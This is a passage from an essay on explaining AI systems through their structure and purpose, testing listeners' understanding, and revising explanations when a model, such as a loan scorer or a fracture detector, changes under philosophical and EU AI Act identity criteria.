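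The researchers conclude that a good explanation must balance the problem domain (the situation the software has to deal with) and the technical domain (how the software deals with it). These correspond roughly to Relevance and Architecture. The right balance depends on the listener's role and experience and on the goal of the explanation. Rukmono and colleagues say the explainer adjusts an "explanation window", which determines how much of the system to cover and in how much detail. A new developer who will repair one component needs a narrow window with a lot of detail, while a manager may need a wide one with little detail.

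Rukmono and colleagues also adapt the Twin Peaks model, which software engineers use to describe how developers alternate between a system's requirements and its design. An explainer likewise moves between problem and solution, and Rukmono and colleagues stress the context around both. Someone explaining a hospital's booking system this way might describe the shortage of appointments, then the part that fills cancelled slots, then the complaints that led developers to change that part. Which side comes first matters less if the explainer will soon return to the other.

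The interviews are limited evidence because they record what people remember and believe about explanations. The researchers wanted to observe real sessions, but only one company agreed. Still, the interviews add evidence about a kind of artifact that *Quarto!* cannot represent.

Rukmono and colleagues review two controlled experiments by Shahin and colleagues. Readers in these experiments understood a software design better when its documentation included the developers' decisions and the reasons for them, and they took no longer to finish their tasks. Such reasons often connect the design's structure to its function.

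### Choosing for an AI system

Somebody explaining an AI system should usually begin with a sentence about its purpose. The learning experiments give no reason to expect that this will teach people more, but it takes only a few seconds and may prevent a serious misunderstanding if the listener doesn't already know the purpose. People are less likely to know the purpose of an AI system than that of a board game, and they may assume the wrong one. For example, a customer who asks her electricity supplier's chat assistant about her bill may think it is there to settle disputes, when the supplier only wants it to answer questions.

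The next step is to describe how the whole system gets from input to output, before the details of any part. For the loan system, an explainer might say: "The bank uses this program to decide which loans are likely to pay off. It takes an application, estimates the chance of repayment and compares that with a limit." The explainer would then describe the formula. This order follows the preferences that McCarthy and Keil found for machines in general. The only support for starting with a list of parts comes from explanations of the board game *Quarto!* that began with the pieces, and nobody has shown that this order helped listeners.

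The board game is also the only source for the finding that explainers devote 60 to 72 per cent of their statements to Architecture. It would be a mistake to use this as a target for explanations of AI. The *Quarto!* listeners needed every rule in order to play, but the applicant can apply for a loan without knowing any of the model's weights. The explainer should decide how much structure to include by asking what the listener has to do. For the loan system, the choices might look like this:

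| Listener | Probably knows already | Needs to hear first | Should hear most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | What a loan is for | What the bank's limit is meant to achieve | The figures behind her refusal and which of them she could change |
| New loan officer | What the bank wants | How an application becomes a decision | When the estimate is unreliable and what to do then |
| New developer | How such models work in general | Who uses the estimate and what its errors cost | The code, the data and the reasons for design choices |

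The answers in the first column are guesses, so an explainer who can talk to the listener should check them. The loan officer may never have learned how the bank profits from loans, and the developer may not know this type of model.

During the explanation, a listener's question is the best sign that it is time to switch sides. The *Quarto!* listener who didn't understand why you would choose a piece for your opponent knew the rule and needed to hear its purpose. An applicant who asks why the limit is 70 per cent needs to hear about the bank's gains and losses rather than the formula again.

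A surprising output calls for a switch in the other direction, toward mechanism. Riveiro and Thill (2022) found that people preferred factual explanations when an automated text classifier did what they expected, and mechanistic ones when it didn't. If the spam filter blocks a message from the lecturer's own department, the lecturer probably wants to know how that happened rather than hear again what spam filters are for. The study used an AI system, but it measured what people wanted, not what they understood.

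Schaffer and colleagues suggest rules for a system that explains itself. It should start with something the user cares about but knows little about, and switch to the other side when the user's interest changes. If the user stays interested but learns nothing more, it should explain the same point again. It can stop when the user knows enough and has no further questions. Schaffer and colleagues also expect people to need both sides, one after the other, when something is complex, new or surprising. The proposals are sensible, but they come from interviews with nine people about *Quarto!*, and the paper doesn't test them on an explanation system.

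The same interviews suggest that explainers shouldn't rely on guessing what a listener wants. An assistant on the bank's website can ask, "Would you like to know how we reached this estimate, or why we require 70 per cent?" Someone writing a letter has to predict where the reader will object and give the reason there. The bank's joined letter does this by explaining the limit in the sentence that mentions it.

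## Testing what the listener has understood

A new loan officer may be able to repeat everything she was told about the bank's loan model and still mishandle the next application. The bank can find this out only by testing her, and it must first decide what she should know and be able to do.

### Comprehension and enabledness

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two things a listener can gain from an explanation. Comprehension is knowing that something is so and being able to put it into words. Enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something. Both vary gradually from shallow to deep.

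Their example is a short program that prints the song "99 bottles", which counts down one bottle per verse. A loop prints a verse, subtracts 1 from a counter and repeats while the counter is above zero. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the loop depends on the counter. One with deep comprehension also sees that the loop changes the number its condition checks, and notices that the program will print "1 bottles". A learner needs only shallow enabledness to make the song start at 77, but needs deep enabledness to rearrange the program so that it prints "1 bottle".

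A person can be better at doing something than at explaining it, or the reverse. Some self-taught programmers write correct loop conditions but can't say why they are correct. Someone who has read a lot about spinning may know about wheels, fibres and twist but be unable to make usable thread. Psychologists call knowledge that a person has but can't apply inert knowledge. People may fail to apply what they know because they lack practice or don't recognise the situations in which it matters.

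Buschmeier and colleagues think extreme cases are rare. Someone with no grasp of a programming problem wouldn't know what to ask a colleague or a chatbot, so deep enabledness requires some comprehension. They associate a good measure of both comprehension and enabledness with agency, the ability to control an artifact and adapt it to one's own goals. They also concede that comprehension can be observed only when a person does something, such as answering a question. The two kinds of test item therefore differ in degree.

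*Technological Understanding* treats understanding itself as a skill. It builds on the philosopher Henk de Regt's view that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory to explain it. It likewise defines understanding an artifact as the ability to recognise how using it can achieve a practical aim. A loan officer who can recite the formula but does not know what to do with an estimate would lack this ability, although Buschmeier and colleagues would credit her with some comprehension. The account suits loan officers and developers because they use or build the model. It suits the refused applicant less well, because the model is the bank's tool and she mainly needs to be able to challenge its result.

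De Regt also proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without exact calculation. *Technological Understanding* adopts a similar criterion for artifacts. This criterion is useful for testing people on AI systems, because nobody can calculate the output of a large neural network by hand. A tester can instead ask in which direction the output would change.

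### Mechanistic and functional understanding

A test also has to cover the right subject matter. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld contrast two ways of understanding why an alarm clock beeps. The mechanistic explanation is that a circuit connects a power source to a buzzer, and the functional one is that the clock beeps to wake its owner. These correspond to structure and function, though Relevance is wider than function.

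They argue that mechanistic and functional understanding have importantly different objects, a claim they call the weak differentiation thesis. More tentatively, they suggest that the two are also different kinds of understanding. Functional understanding involves a standard and a point of view, such as the owner's. It also requires less knowledge of causes. We can be satisfied that the clock beeps to wake its owner without knowing whether it works electronically or pneumatically, but a mechanistic explanation has to get this right.

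Someone writing a test needs only the weak thesis, but can use the arguments for the stronger one to choose questions. To test understanding of function, they can ask whether the system did well, and for whom. A question about mechanism should have an answer that would change if the system worked differently.

A 2014 experiment by Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne provides a model for such items. People read about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckled pattern comes from a certain gene and attracts the butterflies that pollinate it. They explained in a sentence why narps have the pattern. Then they learned another fact, such as that the pattern has high contrast, and judged whether it would also be true of other plants. People who had explained the pattern by its function were more likely than the rest to extend the fact to a plant that also attracts butterflies, and less likely to extend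 it to a plant with the same gene.

An explainer can adapt the narp test to the loan model by describing two more banks. The second bank uses the same formula as the original, but a state guarantee covers part of its losses. The third uses a neural network but gains and loses the same amounts as the original. The listener then says which bank will probably share the original's limit of 70 per cent, and at which bank a missed payment would lower an applicant's estimate by the same amount as at the original. The limit depends on gains and losses, so the third bank will probably share it. The effect of a missed payment depends on the formula, so it will be the same at the second. A listener who gets only one of these right probably understands one side of the model's dual nature better than the other.

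### Writing items for an AI system

An item can test comprehension or enabledness, and it can concern Architecture, Relevance or a bridge between them. A test for the loan officer could include one of each combination:

| | Comprehension | Enabledness |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | An applicant takes on more debt and nothing else changes. What happens to her estimate? (It falls.) | An applicant with a good income and no debts gets an estimate of 5 per cent. Which entry do you check first? (Missed payments.) |
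| Relevance | What does the bank want the estimates for? (To make loans that earn money on average.) | A refused applicant asks whether the bank thinks she can't afford the loan. What do you tell her? (The limit marks the point where the bank would lose money, and she might well repay.) |
| Bridge | Why is the limit 70 per cent rather than 50? (A default costs the bank more than a repaid loan earns.) | On a new type of loan, the bank gains 2,000 euros if the borrower repays and loses 3,000 otherwise. An applicant's estimate is 63 per cent. Do you lend? (Yes, because the break-even point is 60 per cent.) |

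The last item is the hardest to answer from memory. An officer who remembers only the 70 per cent limit will refuse the loan. To answer correctly, she has to know where the limit comes from and work out a new one. Buschmeier and colleagues recommend this kind of change for testing deeper enabledness, and tasks close to those in the explanation for testing shallower enabledness. They also suggest asking people how they solved a task. If the officer approves the loan but can't say why, her comprehension is probably shallow, or she guessed.

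The item should tell the loan officer to assume that the estimate is reliable for the new loan. Otherwise, a careful officer might reasonably refuse because the model was trained on a different type of loan.

Someone who knows nothing will get about half of true-or-false questions right by guessing. Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem, and well-chosen wrong answers can also show what a listener has misunderstood. For the question about the limit, the wrong answers might include "because 70 per cent of applicants repay" and "to protect applicants from debts they can't afford".

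It also helps to give the test to a few people who haven't heard the explanation. The item about taking on more debt would probably prove useless, because most people would guess that debts count against an applicant. The bank should also decide whether officers may look things up. Buschmeier and colleagues count the flexible use of outside help as part of enabledness, so officers who have a handbook at work should have it during the test.

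Asking officers how well they understood can't replace testing them. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld discuss the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand the mechanisms of things like helicopters and flush toilets. One suggested cause is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. An officer who has used the loan program for a month could easily make the same mistake.

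When no short formula predicts a system's output, the test writer has to run the system to get the correct answers. If an item asks which of two messages the university's spam filter will block, the test writer should send both through the filter before grading the answers.

### An experiment with 104 listeners

In *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth and colleagues tested whether joining Architecture and Relevance in an explanation helps listeners. Five student assistants from the research project explained the board game *Quarto!* to students who had never played it. The listeners believed the explainers were ordinary participants. The assistants had practised telling Architecture from Relevance in a half-hour workshop. They spoke without a script, and each gave all three kinds of explanation.

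One kind of explanation focused on Architecture and another on Relevance. In the third kind, which joined the two, the assistants had to give both sides about equal room and point out how the game's design enables or limits strategies. Coders who didn't know which kind they were reading then classified what was said. The remaining utterances were mostly filler and small talk.

| | Mostly Architecture | Mostly Relevance | Joined |
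|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners tested | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| Explainer's utterances about Architecture | 71.7% | 26.0% | 44.4% |
| Explainer's utterances about Relevance | 5.9% | 57.1% | 38.7% |
| Average length of the conversation | 4 min 26 s | 8 min 34 s | 7 min 35 s |

Afterwards the listeners answered 25 agree-or-disagree questions that measured comprehension, 13 about Architecture and 12 about Relevance. Another six questions measured enabledness. Each showed a situation in the game and offered three to eight answers.

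Terfloth and colleagues expected explanations focused on Architecture to produce better comprehension, explanations focused on Relevance to produce better enabledness, and joined explanations to produce the most of both. They used an F test, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the kind of explanation made no difference.

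Comprehension did not differ between the three groups (F(2,101) = 0.70, p = .500). Enabledness was similar in the two groups that heard one-sided explanations, although one explanation was mostly about rules and the other mostly about how to win. Terfloth and colleagues then pooled these two groups and compared them with the group that heard joined explanations. The joined group scored higher on enabledness, by a little under half a standard deviation (F(1,102) = 4.83, p = .030), but not on comprehension.

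The proposed reason is that players must combine what the rules allow with what is worth doing when they choose a move, and only the joined explanations connected the two. Listeners could answer the factual questions after hearing mainly about one or the other.

### How strong the evidence is

The enabledness result depends on pooling the one-sided groups. When Terfloth and colleagues compared all three groups separately, the test gave p = .087, above the usual .05 threshold. The joined group did not score significantly higher than the Architecture group (p = .156). Its advantage over the Relevance group had a p-value of .020, or .064 after correction for multiple comparisons. Terfloth and colleagues nevertheless say in their discussion that joined explanations produced better enabledness than *either* one-sided kind, which these tests don't establish.

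Pooling the one-sided groups is defensible, since the paper describes the comparison as planned and the theory contrasts joined explanations with one-sided ones. But the paper also justifies pooling by the groups' similar results, which nobody could have known beforehand. The pooled comparison also tested two outcomes, comprehension and enabledness. A strict correction for two tests would lower the significance threshold to .025, which the result would not meet.

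The finding also depends on excluding two of more than a hundred participants, which makes it fragile. The two had failed a question designed to catch inattentive people, so excluding them is reasonable, and Terfloth and colleagues openly report that the effect is no longer significant with them included (p = .111).

The six enabledness questions were a noisy measure, with a reliability of .49, where 1 means that the questions agree perfectly about who does well. Researchers usually hope for at least .70. Terfloth and colleagues argue that the true effect is probably larger than the one they measured, because noise hides real differences. This argument assumes we already know that there is an effect. Noise also makes a study less likely to detect a real effect, and significant results from such studies tend to exaggerate the size of the effect.

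Joined explanations lasted about 70 per cent longer than those focused on Architecture, so the extra time could explain an advantage over that group, but not over the Relevance group, whose explanations were at least as long as the joined ones.

A more serious difficulty in judging whether bridges help is that the coders recorded how much of each explanation concerned Architecture and how much concerned Relevance, but not how often the explainer connected the two. The explanations that connected them were also the most balanced, so the balance alone might have helped. Terfloth and colleagues found no relationship between how often a conversation switched sides and how much the listener learned. But an explainer can switch from rules to strategy without connecting them, so this neither supports nor rules out an effect of bridges.

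The explainers also knew which kind of explanation they were giving and had learned the theory behind the study, so they may have unintentionally put more effort into the joined explanations. However, listeners rated all three kinds as about equally natural.

The evidence for joined explanations is weak, but it is still reasonable to prefer them when a listener has to act. They take only a few more minutes, and the refused applicant's letter shows how a bridge can reveal an option that neither side reveals alone. The experiment is less informative about order. Its joined explanations usually opened with Architecture, and among these, the amount of Architecture at the start did not predict how well listeners did. With only 33 listeners, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

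### Are Architecture and Relevance two things to know?

The questionnaire was supposed to score comprehension of Architecture and Relevance separately, but the questions didn't divide that way. Terfloth and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups questions according to whether the same people tend to get them right. In two earlier samples, of 157 and 134 people, questions about Architecture and Relevance ended up in the same groups. When the researchers tried to confirm the two-part structure with the 104 listeners, the analysis produced no usable solution, so they combined the scores.

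This doesn't refute the dual nature thesis. Pupils who know a country's rivers may also know its mountains, because they paid attention in the same lessons, but rivers and mountains are still different things. The weak differentiation thesis survives for the same reason, since it concerns what people understand, regardless of who understands it.

The result does count against a psychological claim that is easy to confuse with the thesis: that listeners have two separate stores of knowledge and can be strong in one while weak in the other. The questionnaire gives no good reason to report two scores. But it isn't strong evidence that people who know more of one kind always know more of the other. Many questions were so easy that nearly everyone got them right, so they were no help in distinguishing who knew more, and the two sets of answers were only moderately correlated (0.35).

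A board game may be an unusually bad way to look for the difference, because someone who has played other games and knows that the opponent chooses your next piece can work out much of the strategy. Knowing that a loan program compares an estimate with 0.70 doesn't let people work out the bank's gains and losses in the same way.

A better test would teach some people only the structure and others only the purpose, then score the questions about each separately. If each group did better on the questions about what it had been taught, that would be good evidence that structure and purpose are separate kinds of knowledge. The *Quarto!* experiment came close to this design, but its combined score hides any such pattern. Terfloth and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend harder questions about a more complex artifact.

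They also conclude that explainable AI researchers should focus less on whether users comprehend a system and more on whether they can make informed decisions with it. Testing decisions is a good idea, but the *Quarto!* results are a poor reason to stop testing comprehension, because the questions were easy and may have hidden real differences.

### Explaining a robot's errors

In 2020, Hindemith and colleagues tested people's understanding of a working robot that learned names for objects. A person told the robot to learn an object, held up a cup and said, "This is a cup." The robot seemed to recognise the cup, but it could detect only a printed marker attached to the cup, similar to a QR code. It accepted only certain phrases and followed a fixed sequence of steps.

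In an online study, 122 people in the United States watched three videos in which the interaction failed, and explained why it failed. In one video, the person turned the marker away from the camera. In another, the person said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup". In the third, the person named the cup before showing it. In each video, the robot said that something had gone wrong.

Before the failures, everyone saw an interaction that worked. A baseline group of 24 people got no further help. Another 38 first watched an instruction video about the robot's components and their limits. Another 29 saw a display of the robot's internal state beside each interaction. The display marked detected objects and recognised sentences in green or red, and an icon showed what the robot was doing. The remaining 31 had both the video and the display.

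People who had both the instruction video and the display explained more errors correctly than any other group (p = .004 or lower for each comparison). Across the three errors, neither clearly helped by itself, though the video alone seems to have helped with the marker error (p = .016 against the baseline). Hindemith and colleagues say that the display alone made some errors harder to explain, but its differences from the baseline on those errors could easily be due to chance (p = .66 and .25).

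The groups that saw the instruction video mentioned the robot's microphone more often when asked about its hardware, but the video alone didn't make people better at explaining the speech error. This looks like inert knowledge, in that they had learned a fact about the robot but couldn't tell when it mattered. Hindemith and colleagues suggest that the display provided the missing information by showing the robot's current state, and that the video made the display easier to interpret. A test that only asks people to list components can therefore miss a difference in understanding that appears when they are asked to explain a failure.

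People who explained all three errors rated the robot as less human-like and easier to use than people who explained none. A better understanding may have caused both ratings, but the study can't establish this, because people who already thought of robots as machines may have found the errors easier to explain. Enthusiasm for technology made no difference.

The study doesn't test whether combining Architecture and Relevance helps. The instruction video and the display both mainly conveyed Architecture, the video in general terms and the display moment by moment. The video also mentioned what some components were useful for, so it wasn't purely structural.

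The study also provides little evidence about learned models. The robot used Google's speech recognition, but all three errors came from rules programmers had written. The results are more relevant to the parts around a model, such as the tariff table behind the electricity supplier's chat assistant, than to its weights.

Terfloth and colleagues cite one study that dealt directly with machine learning. In 2020, Yim Register and Amy Ko found that learners gained more agency when an explanation of an algorithm used personally meaningful data. Their study changed the data in the explanation rather than adding a link between the algorithm and its purpose. Terfloth and colleagues consider it an open question whether the benefit of explanations that join structure and purpose extends to AI systems, where the structure is partly hidden and people disagree about the purpose.

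A first test could use the loan model. Two groups of loan officers would hear explanations of the same length, with the same facts about the formula and the bank's aims, but only one explanation would say why the limit is 70 per cent. Both groups would then decide on applications for the new loan, which has a break-even point of 60 per cent. If the officers who had heard the reason for the old limit were better at noticing that it no longer applied, hearing that reason would be the most likely cause.

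## Revising the explanation when the system changes

An explanation describes one version of a system. If the bank retrains its loan model next month, part of what its loan officers learned will be wrong, and somebody has to work out which part. Philosophers have proposed a criterion for whether a changed artifact is still the same artifact, and the European AI Act contains a legal one. Both apply to the system as a whole, so neither shows which statements in the explanation need revising.

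### Function and something more

Function alone is too crude a criterion for sorting artifacts into kinds. The philosopher David Wiggins objected that clocks can be made of very different materials and run on very different mechanisms, so an account of a pendulum clock is little help in understanding a quartz watch. Carrara and Vermaas (2009), in *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds*, answer that a criterion can combine function with some other feature of the artifact, a combination they call "function+".

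The candidate addition that Carrara and Vermaas describe comes from engineering and has two parts, an operational principle and a normal configuration. An artifact's operational principle is how its parts work together to achieve its purpose. An aeroplane's wing produces lift because of its shape, especially its sharp trailing edge, when it meets the air at an angle. The normal configuration is the general shape and arrangement that engineers agree best embodies the principle, such as a car's four wheels and liquid-cooled engine at the front. Two aeroplanes with different numbers of seats can share both the principle and the configuration. Carrara and Vermaas allow that other additions might do as well.

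Under their criterion, artifacts with the same structure can be of different kinds. A chemical plant may contain two identical lengths of pipe, one that carries a fluid and one that holds the installation together. If function depends on use or causal role, the pipes are different kinds of artifact. An object can also change kind over time. On the same accounts of function, a flatiron that somebody now uses as a doorstop is no longer an iron.

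The criterion sorts artifacts into kinds, which is what an explainer needs. One explanation covers two identical pipes that both carry fluid. Likewise, if a retrained model has the same function, operational principle and normal configuration as before, an explanation at that level of detail should still fit. A more detailed explanation, such as one that lists which inputs count most, could be false even though the model is still of the same kind.

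### Ferrario's criterion for AI systems

Andrea Ferrario, a philosopher in Zurich, has applied this criterion to AI systems in two papers and describes it differently in each. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (June 2025), he defined it as the combination of function, operational principle and normal configuration, and called it "technological identity". Carrara and Vermaas originally offered that combination as only one option, and they used the name for just the operational principle and the configuration. Alexander Graham Bell designed his first telephone to help the hard of hearing and later ones for long-distance communication. Carrara and Vermaas suggest that some of these telephones were technologically identical but had different functions, which would be impossible if technological identity included function.

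Ferrario then argues that AI systems don't fit the engineering version. He says they have no universal operational principle, because what counts as working correctly depends on local norms for things like accuracy and fairness. He adds that most also lack a standard configuration. In his argument about norms, he seems to confuse how a system works with how well it ought to work. For example, a hospital can demand fairer predictions without changing how the system's parts produce them.

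He replaces both elements with trustworthiness. A system's trustworthiness profile is the set of commitments, or "contracts", it must meet, and its trustworthiness level is a number that summarises how well it meets them. Two systems are identical at a given time if they perform the same task and have the same profile and level. A system at one time is the same system at a later time if it has the same task, profile and level at both. In a toy example, the only commitment concerns accuracy, and the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if it is at least 70 but below 90 per cent, and 0 if it is lower. A fall from 96 to 91 per cent would leave the system the same, but a further fall to 89 per cent would make it a different one.

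In his example closest to medical practice, a company sells two hospitals a tool for finding small bone fractures in X-rays. One hospital retrains its copy often with carefully chosen data, while the other retrains rarely, with poorer data and little checking. After a while the first copy performs better, so the two are no longer identical, and the second copy is also no longer the system its hospital bought. An explanation written for both hospitals would at least need new claims about reliability.

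An explainer can't rely on the criterion alone. In another of his examples, two parcel-sorting machines run different deep-learning models but count as identical because they have the same profile and level. A description of how one model works would still be false of the other.

The formula also conflicts with one of Ferrario's own conclusions. In his example, a bug makes a fitness app's advice worse, and engineers then replace the model and restore the original trustworthiness level. Ferrario concludes that the app did not persist, but the formula implies that it did, because it compares only the two end points, where everything matches. He mentions a continuous path between them, which would support his conclusion, but the formula leaves it out.

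In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, Ferrario (2026) explains the plus sign as "contextual embedding", the social and normative setting in which people design and use an artifact. He attributes this explanation to Carrara and Vermaas and places the operational principle and normal configuration under contextual embedding. In Carrara and Vermaas's account, however, the plus sign does not add the social setting. People's intentions matter in that account because they can determine an artifact's function. The emphasis on social setting is therefore Ferrario's own, and the 2025 description is closer to the source.

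His main example from 2026 is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease breaks out, mostly among older people, and the provider retrains the model every night for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a component that shows staff what would have changed a patient's priority. Hospital engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the new component's explanations have become tautological and are no use in conversations with families.

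By Ferrario's criterion, the fairness constraints and the new component change the profile, so the system has persisted only if the provider had planned for these changes. The example also shows that stable accuracy is poor evidence that an old explanation still holds. The provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions, and an explanation that fits this hospital's altered copy may not fit the other copies.

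### When the AI Act counts a system as new

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, gives the current wording. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as what its provider means people to use it for. This includes the setting and the conditions that the provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The term covers a system's function only as the provider describes it, so a hospital that finds another use for the system does not change its intended purpose. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

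A "substantial modification" is a change to a system after it has gone on the market or into service. It must be a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It must also either affect compliance with those requirements or modify the system's intended purpose. The definition therefore covers changes in structure as well as function. Recital 128, which Ferrario quotes, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Under the recital, the changed system should count as a new AI system and undergo a new assessment.

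Legally, a structural change matters only if it affects compliance, so new weights don't automatically make a new system. The exemption for planned changes makes legal sense because the initial conformity assessment has already covered them. But planned retraining can still make an explanation false, so people explaining the system can't rely on that exemption.

Ferrario argues that the Act in effect applies his criterion to changes over time but has no rule for deciding whether two systems are the same at a given time. He imagines a vendor that offers face-recognition systems built on the same models to two airports. One system is faster and much more expensive. Officials consider the systems the same because passengers have to queue anyway, but the vendor disagrees. Under Ferrario's criterion, whether they are the same depends partly on whether speed is one of the documented commitments.

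He recommends that providers state intended purposes precisely enough to test, and that they report trustworthiness in a standard form with one overall level. Precisely stated purposes would also help people who explain the system. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* likewise reports that providers are responsible for describing a "clear and unambiguous" intended purpose. An overall level is less useful for explanation because it can stay the same when fairness improves and accuracy falls, even though an earlier statement about accuracy has become false.

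The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to its preamble, technical standards and national assessment frameworks were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products such as medical devices. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

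### Three changes to a fracture detector

This example, with invented figures, shows which sentences of an explanation a change to the system affects. An emergency department explains its fracture detector to new doctors like this: "We use the tool to choose which X-rays a radiologist must check before the patient goes home. It estimates the chance of a fracture from the image. It flags every image with an estimate of at least 10 per cent, because we consider a missed fracture nine times as bad as an unnecessary check." The 10 per cent threshold is a break-even point, like the bank's limit. Ten images with that estimate should include about one fracture, and missing it would be as bad as nine unnecessary checks.

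If the manufacturer retrains the model on more images, the model's weights change. The sentences about the department's purpose and its view of missed fractures can stay, because neither has changed. Any description of the training sample or of what the model responds to needs rewriting, and so do worked examples such as "this wrist scored 14 per cent".

The sentence about the limit is a bridge that depends on the estimates being reliable, so it needs checking. Suppose 20 of every 100 images with an estimate of 10 per cent now show a fracture. Some images just below the limit will go unchecked even though their real chance of a fracture is well above 10 per cent. The department must correct the estimates or lower the limit before it can give the old reason again. If the estimates are still reliable, doctors who heard only the short explanation don't need a new one.

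**A system's purpose can change while its weights stay the same.** Suppose researchers at the hospital start using the estimates to select patients for a trial of a new plaster cast. They consider it four times as bad to include somebody without a fracture as to leave out somebody with one, so their limit should be 80 per cent. The explainer can keep the description of the learned model word for word, but has to revise the parts that cover whose purpose the tool serves, its goal, the use plan, the standard, the limit and the reason for the limit. If the researchers kept the limit of 10 per cent, the software would be the same, but the old reason for that limit would not apply to their trial.

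This case is awkward for Ferrario, who treats the technical task of most high-risk systems as equivalent to their intended purpose. "Predict fractures using X-rays" describes both the emergency department's use and the researchers'. His criterion would distinguish the two uses only if the two groups documented different commitments.

**Same weights and purpose, new patients.** The department starts treating children, whose growth plates can look like fractures on an X-ray. If the manufacturer trained the model on adults, it may give high estimates for children without fractures. Suppose that only 2 of every 100 children with an estimate of 10 per cent have a fracture. Checking all 100 would prevent two missed fractures, which count as much as 18 unnecessary checks, but 98 of the checks would be unnecessary.

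The sentence about the department's aim is still true, and so is any description of the weights. The bridge between the two is false for children, because the estimates for them no longer support a limit of 10 per cent. The revised explanation should specify that the limit applies only to adults and include instructions for doctors on handling children's X-rays.

The identity criteria give different verdicts on these changes, and none of the verdicts would tell the explainer which sentences to rewrite.

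| Change | Carrara and Vermaas | Ferrario | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Same kind, if the tool works on the same principle and in the same configuration | Same system, if the profile and level match | New system only if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| New purpose | Different kind, if the trial gives the tool a new function | Same system, if the task, profile and level match | New system if the provider changes the intended purpose without having planned to |
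| New patients | Same kind | Different system, if the level drops | Probably not new, because nobody has changed the system |

The last verdict depends on the manufacturer's documents, since the intended purpose includes the conditions of use. If the instructions specify adults, using the tool on children departs from its intended purpose. The manufacturer changes that purpose if it later extends the instructions to children.

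### Noticing a change

An explainer may not hear about a change, as when the hospital engineers in the triage example altered the system without the provider's oversight. It helps to label the explanation with the date, the model's version and the current limit, and to keep a few X-rays with the tool's estimates for them so that anyone can run the images again. If the estimate for a wrist X-ray was 14 per cent and is now 31, somebody has changed the model or the code around it.

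Saved images can't reveal a change in patients, because the tool will still give the old images the same estimates. To detect one, the department has to compare recent estimates with what radiologists found, including in a sample of images the tool didn't flag. It has to make this comparison separately for groups such as children. Neither check will detect a new purpose, because the researchers could use the estimates for their trial for years without affecting either result. The explainer therefore also has to ask people what they are using the tool for.

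## Judging whether two descriptions are enough

Explaining an AI system through its structure, its function and the bridges between them assumes that the dual nature thesis is right, and philosophers have criticised the thesis since 2002. The word "nature" makes it easy to confuse two claims. On the strong reading, an artifact such as a screwdriver has two natures, one physical and one intentional. On the weak reading, it may have only one nature, but people need an account of both its structure and its function to understand it fully.

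The Delft philosophers have supported both readings, and Vaccari (2011) quotes passages for each in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*. The programme's 2002 founding statement described two ways of conceptualising artifacts, which is the weak claim. In 2006, Wybo Houkes and Anthonie Meijers wrote that the thesis "quite clearly and unabashedly addresses the ontology of artifacts", meaning what kind of things they are.

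The weak claim, that an artifact needs two descriptions, doesn't imply the strong claim, that it has two natures. A musician can describe a melody by its notes and an engineer by its frequencies, but that doesn't mean the melody has two natures. An explainer needs only the weak claim. An applicant refused a loan has to hear about both the program's formula and the bank's aims, whether or not the program has two natures.

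### Why two natures rather than four

Mitcham (2002), in *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, asked why the programme stopped at two natures. An artifact has physical, chemical and dynamic characteristics, and people relate to it through intentions, uses and adaptations, so there could be three, four or more. Mitcham also doubted that a hand tool and a computer have the same dual character.

Mitcham's other worry was historical. He placed the Delft project in a longer effort to understand things that includes phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. Edmund Husserl had called for a return "to the things themselves", and Martin Heidegger analysed tools in 1927. Phenomenologists reject the sharp division between mind and body that philosophers associate with Descartes. Mitcham asked whether the dual nature of artifacts merely continues that division and is open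 to the same objections.

In *Reply to Critics*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) answered that the main division among properties is between intentional and non-intentional ones. An artifact's function, cultural meaning and beauty are intentional properties, and its physical, chemical and biological properties are non-intentional. These two kinds cover every property an artifact may have, so there is no third nature.

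This answer shows that the two classes cover every property, but not that either class is a single nature. Every property is either intentional or not, just as every animal either is or isn't a cat. On the weak reading, the number of classes matters much less, since an explainer can subdivide either one whenever a listener needs it.

Kroes and Meijers replied that their problem was different from Descartes's. Philosophers of mind ask whether the mental is reducible to the physical. Engineers would need to combine physical and functional thinking even if functions were reducible, so the Delft programme could leave open whether they are. *Technical artefacts* similarly excludes the general problem of uniting physical and intentional concepts, which it calls "much more daunting".

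Leaving open whether functions reduce to physical properties is a good defence of the weak reading, but not of the strong one. If functions are physical properties, it is hard to see why artifacts would have two fundamental natures. Yet Kroes and Meijers insisted in the same reply that by "nature" they meant an artifact's fundamental character.

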